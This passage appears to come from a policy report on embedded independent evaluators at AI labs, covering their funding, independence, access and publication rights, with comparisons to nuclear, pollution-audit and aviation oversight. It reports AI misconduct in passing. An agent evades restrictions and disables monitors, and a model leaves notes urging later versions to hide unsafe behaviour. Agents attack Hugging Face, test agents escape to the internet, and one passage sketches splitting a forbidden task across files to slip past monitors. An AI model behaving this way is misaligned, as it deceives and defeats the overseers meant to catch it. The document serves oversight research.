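Evaluators at a lab could adopt much of the residents' routine. One could start the day by reading the overnight alerts from the systems that monitor AI agents, and checking which training runs are active and which safeguards are switched off. That evaluator could then attend the training team's daily meeting to learn what engineers plan to change. Later, the evaluators could read every new entry in the lab's incident tracker and choose two or three to investigate. Once a week, they could check whether the tracker includes the problems they found themselves.

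A small team would find far more if it chose which transcripts to read by risk. Suppose a lab's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week, and in 100 of them the agent tries to get around a restriction. If evaluators read 300 transcripts at random, they have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Suppose also that 5,000 of the transcripts come from agents that work for hours with internet access, and that these contain 90 of the 100 attempts. If the team reads 300 transcripts from that group instead, it should expect to see about five attempts, and its chance of seeing at least one is above 99%.

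The method works only if the team is right about where the risk is. At Davis-Besse, the belief that leaks would be noticed early was wrong, and inspectors using a sampling plan based on it would have looked elsewhere. The evaluators could guard against this by taking 60 of their 300 transcripts at random from the other 95,000. These 60 would almost certainly miss the 10 remaining attempts. But if the team had badly misjudged the risk and agents were evading restrictions in 5% of those 95,000 transcripts, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

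The team would also need outside specialists to call on. Six people are unlikely to include experts in every training method, in computer security and in the internal workings of models. When one of them sees something odd in a training run, a named person outside the team should be able to examine it, and the lab's confidentiality terms must allow that. The team should also record who took on the question and when they will answer, so that it is not filed without follow-up.

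Grading would be harder to copy because standards are far more settled in the nuclear industry than in AI. If a steam generator leaks more than three gallons of the reactor's cooling water a day, the resident must report it to NRC headquarters. No comparable limit exists for how often a model may try to evade its monitors during training. Any trigger that a lab and its evaluators agreed on would be an informed guess, without the decades of operating experience behind a plant's risk assessment.

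The NRC's new test of actual impact would be a particularly bad test to borrow. An agent that tries to disable its monitor and fails has had no actual impact, yet the evaluators are there to find such attempts.

A nuclear plant also needs a licence, which the NRC can withdraw, so it has some reason to act on even a small finding. After the two violations at Palisades, the plant reviewed the root cause and strengthened its radiation controls, although the NRC had imposed no penalty. No American AI lab needed a licence to train a model in 2026. A lab that ignored a similar finding would have risked little more than bad publicity, and only if the evaluators could publish the finding.

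## Choosing and paying the evaluators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but a nuclear plant cannot choose its resident inspector or stop that inspector's salary. Anthropic and OpenAI had far more control over their evaluators in 2026. Each lab chose which organisations to let in, and Anthropic paid one of them directly.

Who chooses an evaluator can matter as much as who pays them, because a lab that picks its own evaluator can favour a lenient one even if it pays them nothing.

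### Who could pay, and who could choose

The quickest arrangement is for the lab to pay the evaluator directly. The lab has the money and can sign a contract within weeks, and it seems fair that a company building a risky technology should pay to have it checked. But the evaluator will want another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" The usual cautionary example is the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls that Andersen ignored signs of fraud when they appeared.

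An evaluator funded by donations has no fee to lose, but the lab can still decline to invite it back. Koivula and Tlaie thought philanthropy was too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors may also have their own interests.

One proposal is an industry pool to which each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors in place of the labs. This would prevent labs from rewarding assessors for favorable reports or punishing them for critical ones. That protection depends on who governs the nonprofit, since labs with enough influence over its board could regain control over the assessors' selection and pay. Companies could also refuse to join.

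According to MINT, Miles Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The NRC works in a similar way. Brundage's institute, AVERI, refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Governments could hire evaluators themselves or license private ones. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reported that a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 includes such a scheme, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the labs for revenue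 and "start rubber-stamping stuff". But governments can lose interest, as the recent cuts to nuclear inspection show. And if a lab can still choose and pay its evaluator from among the licensed firms, most of the risk Freedman described remains. Unusually good evidence for this comes from India.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. A private firm visits the plant three times, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the firm. The safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

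Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and a central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

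The researchers also arranged for staff from engineering colleges to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeating the measurements. If each reading was selected independently, an auditor who invented ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

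Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particulate matter (fine dust and soot in chimney gas), and an implausible 73% had readings in the narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

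In the new system, that figure was about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned and faced checks. So the improvement came at least partly from firms changing what they reported when their incentives changed, not just from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of this difference came from cleaner wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

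The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely moved. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear the consequences, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

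Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as one package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the scheme began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect, though it was not randomised separately. The researchers doubted that higher pay alone would have helped, because unsupervised auditors could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. They also warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over time. Some auditors seem to have kept under-reporting pollution even under the new rules, since 39% of their dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

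Gujarat's auditors were already licensed, could lose their licences and had to rotate, but their audits were still unreliable. That earlier failure may be the most useful part of this result for AI, because Koivula and Tlaie recommended rotating assessors and Fathom recommends licences. Both are reasonable additions, but Gujarat gives little reason to expect them to work while the lab still chooses its assessors.

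Back-checks would only partly transfer to AI labs. A pool could pay a second organisation to re-read a random fifth of the transcripts that an embedded team had classified, or to repeat some of its attacks on a lab's monitoring system. But a checker can't measure whether a model is aligned the way it can measure emissions from a chimney. Two competent teams could disagree about alignment in good faith, and a bonus for agreeing with the checker would encourage evaluators to guess what the checker thinks.

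Random assignment poses a different problem because an embedded evaluator may need months to learn a lab's systems, whereas a pollution auditor can start work at an unfamiliar factory on the day they arrive. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments longer than a year where auditors have much to learn about each client.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

American aviation took delegation further by letting the manufacturer's own staff do much of the regulator's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, had long allowed some company engineers to approve technical work on its behalf. It used to authorise these engineers individually, but under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, it authorised the company as a whole and Boeing selected the people who would act for the FAA. About 1,500 people did this work while remaining on Boeing's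 payroll, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

The arguments for delegation were reasonable. The FAA could not have hired enough specialists to check every component of an airliner, and the people who had worked on a new design usually understood it best. Commercial flying had also become extremely safe during decades of delegation.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA had not been adequately aware of what the software did. The panel also found signs of undue pressure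 on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA.

In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding engineers in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

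Congress kept delegation, but a law of December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual engineers again, gave them advisers inside the agency and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with their work. Separately, in November 2019, the FAA had taken over from Boeing the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. It returned part of that job in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks.

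These reforms reduced Boeing's control over selection without changing who paid. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Under a "pay but not select" arrangement, the payer must therefore also be unable to vary the pay afterwards.

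The 737 MAX is weaker evidence than Gujarat because it is one aircraft with no comparison group, and Boeing's managers and an understaffed FAA also contributed to the failure. Embedded evaluators are also not a lab's employees, so the closest parallel is with the internal checking teams in the White House accord. But the case shows that people can know a product intimately and have a formal duty to an outside body, yet still fail to pass on what they know.

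### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside the lab. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes trying to make Anthropic's models misbehave. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

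For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or four times the largest contribution under Koivula and Tlaie's formula. The money may not all be fees for evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* described it as an investment in expanding capacity. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture intends to do similar work for other AI developers. It may hope to recover its own $1 billion that way.

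Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the matter was important and urgent. It thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Because no pool existed, direct funding was a defensible way to start quickly.

The harder problem is that Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies expanded their commercial partnership, and Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group. According to the press release on Business Wire, they planned a joint product to help companies write software with AI, and others for regulated industries such as banking and health care. If Faculty's evaluators concluded that a new Claude model was unsafe, their parent company, Accenture, would have to explain to its clients why it had been recommending Claude. Accenture would therefore have a reason to hope for good results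 even if Anthropic never mentioned the next contract.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition under all but a very loose reading of "significant".

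Accenture may be harder to pressure than a small nonprofit, because it is too large for any one lab to ruin and has a reputation to protect, especially if it wants to evaluate several labs. But Arthur Andersen's size did not keep it honest. And in a market where the client chooses the evaluator, a reputation for leniency may be what wins business, an incentive that Duflo and colleagues identified among auditors in Gujarat.

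Anthropic could remove part of the problem while still paying Faculty, for example by fixing the fee for all five years in advance and letting an outside body decide whether to renew or replace the team. This would not address the joint sales business, which Accenture would have to wind down or separate from Faculty thoroughly enough to convince outsiders that the two were independent.

### METR's donors and their connections

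METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Its income comes mainly from donations. Supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. METR does not accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million.

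The labs do give METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units by which labs measure model use. Running long tests on the best models is expensive, so if a lab withdrew this help, METR could still pay its staff, but much of their research could become slower or impossible.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence on other grounds, pointing to its connections with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor the executives who run them fund its work. This only partly answers Sacks, whose complaint extends to personal connections and to money from people who have invested in Anthropic. METR's published rule on donations covers employees and does not mention investors.

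Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) traced METR to a team inside the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. Several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI.

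METR probably could not have avoided all of this, because most people who know how to examine a frontier model learned at a frontier lab or alongside people who work at one. METR's partial disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence against simple favouritism. It is weaker evidence against shared assumptions, which could lead friendly and honest evaluators to neglect the same questions as the lab. METR could reduce the suspicion by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI companies, and a lab could invite a second team with a different background and different funders.

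Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is partly owned by OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, unless Anthropic has sold its stake. Anthropic took part in a $50 million funding round for Goodfire in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), and Amodei called the company's field of research "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Goodfire later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*. In November 2026 it agreed to work inside OpenAI.

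Anthropic's stake in Goodfire gives nobody a reason to be lenient with OpenAI. If anything, Anthropic would benefit from unfavorable findings. The more likely problem is that OpenAI withholds sensitive information for fear of where it might end up, which could weaken the assessment. Goodfire also sells its services to AI developers, so it has the usual commercial incentive to please a client. Anthropic bans evaluators from holding equity in the lab, but a separate rule is needed for labs that hold equity in evaluators.

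### A very short list of candidates

It is hard to find enough evaluators who meet strict independence rules. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six it sent to Anthropic were more than 12% of the organisation. Teams of the same size at five labs would take more than 60%, leaving few people for METR's other research or for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

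Six people may be too few even for one lab. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

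Money will help increase the supply of evaluators, but not immediately. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, but embedded work needs scarcer skills. Clubic reported that Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to be aligned. The obvious recruits are lab employees, but they may still own shares they cannot yet sell, as Koivula and Tlaie pointed out. Other recruits may hope to work at a lab later.

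Evaluators also need good security, because they will hold some of the labs' most valuable secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive, but a lab could reasonably ask about security incidents before giving an evaluator access.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. His worry is sound. If two or three organisations with similar donors and similar training examine every lab, they may all miss the same danger. A lab that fell out with one of them would also have few replacements. Anthropic expects labs to work with several evaluators at once, which would help reduce the risk of them all missing the same danger.

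More evaluators would also make it easier for each lab to shop for a friendly one, as the plants in Gujarat did. Duflo and colleagues thought that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to guard their reputations, but that recent American history showed this was not enough without regulatory oversight. A larger field would therefore be safer if someone other than the lab chose the evaluator. An independent fund could keep a public list of qualified evaluators and choose from it for each lab. The lab could strike one name if it published its reason. OpenAI could then reject an evaluator part-owned by Anthropic, for example, but could not keep rejecting evaluators until it got the one it liked best.

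## Setting what the evaluators may see

Even an evaluator the lab didn't choose and doesn't pay will learn little if the lab controls what they see. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR's team access to its systems with listed exceptions, while OpenAI listed what each assessor could access.

### Which records answer which question

During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started leaving notes instructing later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To investigate such a case properly, outsiders would need several kinds of material.

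The team can use checkpoints to find when the behaviour began. If the lab saved 64 copies of the model during training, and the behaviour persisted once it had appeared, the team could test a copy from the middle, rule out half of them and repeat. Six rounds would identify the first affected copy. But if the model leaves such a note only once in a thousand attempts, the team needs about 3,000 attempts per round for a 95% chance of seeing one. Checkpoints are therefore of little use without the computing power to run them.

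Training data and rewards help explain why the behaviour began. The team could compare the scores of attempts in which the model left a note with the scores of similar attempts in which it didn't. Higher scores for the attempts with notes would suggest that training had encouraged the notes. To be more confident, the team would have to change the grader and repeat part of the training, which requires the lab's code and machines. In October METR said that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to both as an employee studying similar questions. That access would include training code and the company's simulation tools, as Mother Jones noted.

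Logs of internal use show whether the model did the same thing while working for the lab's staff. They are most useful with the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, because that text may reveal whether the model thought it was being watched. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

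Evaluators can use monitoring records to check whether the lab noticed worrying behaviour. They can search the logs for episodes that the monitor did not flag, and check whether any deployment ran without a monitor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives monitor coverage and the company's response to worrying behaviour as examples of risks that depend on procedures as much as on the model.

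Internal messages show what people did about a serious safety flag. A lab's policy may require a review of every such flag, and a completed form may record that the review took place, but the messages from that week could show that two engineers objected or that a manager had already promised a launch date.

Private conversations with employees can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio. It matters who picks the employees. If 3 of a lab's 200 engineers know about a flaw in a monitor and the lab approves 20 engineers for interviews, there is only a 27% chance that the list includes any of the three, even if the lab chooses at random. If all 200 may approach the evaluators, the evaluators can learn of the flaw as long as one of the three speaks up.

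Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) presents Apollo's four questions about subversion (whether it occurs in training, in testing or in internal use, and whether monitors would detect it) as claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue. If a lab withholds one kind of record, an evaluator may have to leave one of these claims unchecked. Good test results, for example, don't show what the model did in internal use, so they can't make up for missing logs of that use.

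### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's access to Anthropic had been growing for about a year before its team began working inside the company. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR received some existing internal documents without redactions, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For its review of the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, it received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access was generous for the time, but METR still had to know what to ask for.

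Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters described in October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. The third adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

METR's six evaluators have laptops, desks and internal tools, and according to Infobae, Anthropic's employees may share information with them just as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material, and details of model architecture (how the company designs its neural networks).

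Excluding customer data seems easy to justify. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations, and a study of internal deployment mostly doesn't need those conversations. The exclusion would matter more if a model behaved worse with customers than with Anthropic's own staff.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, most of which have nothing to do with a model's risks. But companies often investigate serious incidents through their lawyers, so the frankest account of what went wrong may be privileged and evaluators may not see it. METR could still reconstruct the events from the logs, but that would take longer.

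Withholding details of a model's architecture is more likely to hinder an alignment assessment than any of the other exclusions. Evaluators can study much of a model's behaviour without knowing its architecture, but Apollo's fourth claim, that monitors would detect subversive reasoning, partly depends on it. Some architectures could let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text. If Anthropic adopted one, METR would have to hear about it from the company or infer it from the model's behaviour.

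SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Narrow access suits this job fairly well, because judging the chapter requires knowledge of biology more than of how Anthropic runs its training, and some of the material could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review. Faculty's work, which will include model evaluations and adversarial testing, was still at an early stage in October. Anthropic said that all its other evaluators had more limited access than METR.

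Most public information about METR's terms comes from Anthropic, but the redactions in METR's assessment of research acceleration offer some confirmation, since METR must have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI tried out deeper access from 21 July to 11 August, when researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested its internal monitoring. They had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under each of the four agreements of 16 November, OpenAI and the assessor first agree on a scope. Depending on what the evaluation needs, the assessor then receives what OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, calls "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

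Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. It will examine the four claims about subversion in two stages. For the first stage, thezvi lists selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI will also supply the tools and computing power for independent tests. UA.News adds relevant code and results of reinforcement learning runs, with rewards and any available reasoning.

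The agreement covers only certain models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to check because Apollo Research cannot see what OpenAI withholds, but Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

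OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a training run therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved that engineer.

In OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, METR may sample checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and examine the monitoring records. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The agreement does not cover problems in other runs or in how staff use the finished model, though the largest run is a sensible place to start. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader test of the company's monitors but have not settled its scope.

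Transluce will spend its six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It will see selected models, the tests and their results, data on how the models behave, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe enough). In the follow-on planned for early 2027, which would last about eight weeks, Transluce would see how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model, a subject that none of the four current assessments covers.

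Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems. Mother Jones considered these terms the vaguest of the four.

The table sets these agreements beside the earlier projects at both labs.

| Engagement | People and time | What they examine | What they may see |
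|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, monitor test | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor AI agents | The systems under test |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Six people, ongoing | Models, safety practices and risk management | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review | The report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | First-tier access |
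| Faculty at Anthropic | Early stage | Model behaviour, including under attack | Less than METR |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitor test | Two people, three weeks | The internal monitoring system | Code, documentation and some technical staff |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, incident investigation | Three people, six days on site | The Hugging Face attack | Records of the attack, but not the model involved |
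| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training records and approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI, alignment assessment | A first phase | The largest reinforcement learning run | That run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and approved researchers |
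| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Training runs and the inside of models | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

### Whether the labs kept their pledges

Employees can follow leads that fall outside an external evaluator's agreement. Suppose an Apollo evaluator reads a model's reasoning and finds signs that it learned a trick from the grader used to train another model, which the agreement doesn't cover. An employee would search the company's documents and ask the engineer who built the grader. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to widen the scope. OpenAI might well agree, but it would then know what Apollo suspected before Apollo had seen any of the additional evidence.

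By that test, OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge by the end of November. thezvi called the access it gave assessors "nothing like employee level", citing the short pilots, the limits on whom assessors may talk to and the lack of access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Von Arx also criticized the lack of Slack access and said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thought METR's project looked extremely narrow. thezvi and Calvin still welcomed the agreements as a first step.

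Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further, arguing that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

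Balesni's account fits the terms that OpenAI and its assessors published, and the case against OpenAI does not depend on it, though people who have just lost their jobs may be inclined to judge their former employer harshly. The dismissals could also affect the assessments directly. OpenAI said the reason for them was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not that was fair, thezvi worried that it would discourage the remaining staff from talking to outsiders. Even engineers in approved conversations, who have permission to talk, may now be careful about what they say.

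OpenAI answers that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it wrote its protocols with the assessors' input.

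This view has some merit. An evaluator who wants to know whether one training run encouraged subversion may learn more from that run's rewards and checkpoints than from broad access to the lab. Apollo's position changed in a similar direction. On 29 September it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and the next day it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the access they needed. Seven weeks later it accepted much less access, though it accurately called the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

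The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI had also begun writing its own by 22 September, when *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Altman's promise already contained a rough standard, which was what an employee can see. OpenAI could have said that it needed six months to meet it.

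Anthropic has largely kept its pledge, though only for one team. Amodei promised ongoing, employee-like access with exceptions, and METR's terms fit that description. The access could still be narrower in practice, for instance if important discussions moved to places METR cannot see.

### The security cost of access

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR, for example, has people working at Anthropic while it assesses a training run at OpenAI. Every extra account and laptop also gives thieves another way to break in.

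The model is probably the easiest thing to protect. An evaluator needs to run a checkpoint and perhaps analyse its internal workings, but doesn't need a copy of it. A lab can keep the files on its own machines, let evaluators submit tests and record every request. Ideas are harder to protect. Technical controls can't contain a training method once an evaluator has learned it, so labs have to rely on contracts and on controlling whom the evaluator works with next.

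Anthropic deals with this by separating METR's six-person team from the rest of METR. The team works under enforceable agreements, and other METR staff stay out of the project, including those who work with Anthropic on other things. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the team to consult a METR specialist when something looks odd. If the same warning sign appears at both Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's people at the two labs may also be unable to discuss it. They could probably still share methods, such as a good way to search transcripts, if both labs agreed in advance which methods belong to METR.

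OpenAI has relied more on physical control. In the summer exercise, an OpenAI employee escorted the two researchers on site, and they used the company's devices, which never left the building. An escort makes theft harder, but also makes it unlikely that other employees will stop by and admit to a problem. The protocols that OpenAI published in November include a secure environment on its premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight from one sensitive job to a conflicting one. Such periods make sense for evaluators who may later work at a rival, but long ones will deter recruits in a field that already has too few.

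Keeping evaluators outside the lab can also create security risks. Many specialist tests require a model with some of its safeguards switched off, and labs have let outside organisations run them. OpenAI disclosed that two testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests and reached the public internet. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls, because the work happens inside the developer's own systems. That is plausible for a lab with good controls, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself.

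Security justifies keeping model files on the premises and separating teams that work for rivals, but not letting the company choose every employee an evaluator may talk to. An approved engineer can reveal a trade secret as easily as an unapproved one, so the list of approved employees mainly affects which problems evaluators hear about. OpenAI could let any employee speak to evaluators privately, under the same confidentiality rules and short list of forbidden subjects.

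Internal messages are a harder case because staff discuss training methods and safety problems in the same conversations. A lab could start by opening the channels where staff discuss incidents, monitoring and releases, and consider requests for others one by one. It would need to record each refusal and why it was made. Outsiders would have little cause for complaint if OpenAI turned down 3 requests out of 50 and all 3 concerned chip designs. But if it turned down 20, mostly about a single training run, the evaluators would know to press for more information about that run.

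## Settling what the evaluators may publish

Evaluators who can read a lab's training records and talk to its engineers may still be unable to tell anyone what they found. The agreement that gives them access usually also limits what they may publish, and in the autumn of 2026 those limits varied as much as the access did.

### When the evidence is also a secret

Suppose a team finds that a lab's monitoring system misses agents that split a forbidden task across several files. Readers can't judge how serious this is without knowing how the trick works and how often it succeeded. The same details would help an attacker, and might help a future model, since labs train their models on text from the internet.

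Trade secrets cause a similar difficulty. If a model learned to hide its mistakes because of how the lab scored its answers, the scoring method caused the danger. But the lab may have spent months developing that method and not want rivals to copy it. A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap between valuable secrets and evidence of risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

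A lab also has a reason to exaggerate how much of its information is confidential. Both companies were considering selling shares to the public, and a company in that position may be tempted to call an embarrassing fact confidential. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim because they would need to see the fact.

### Rules that a lab and its evaluators could adopt

Under the strictest rule, evaluators may publish nothing without the lab's approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required testers to submit any publication for written approval. Confidential information included everything an unreleased model produced, so a tester who saw such a model misbehave needed permission to describe it. In one excerpt, the terms of the contract were also confidential.

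OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's (2025) post about OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The experiments tested whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. METR made 17 recommendations and disclosed OpenAI's approval right in a note at the top of the post.

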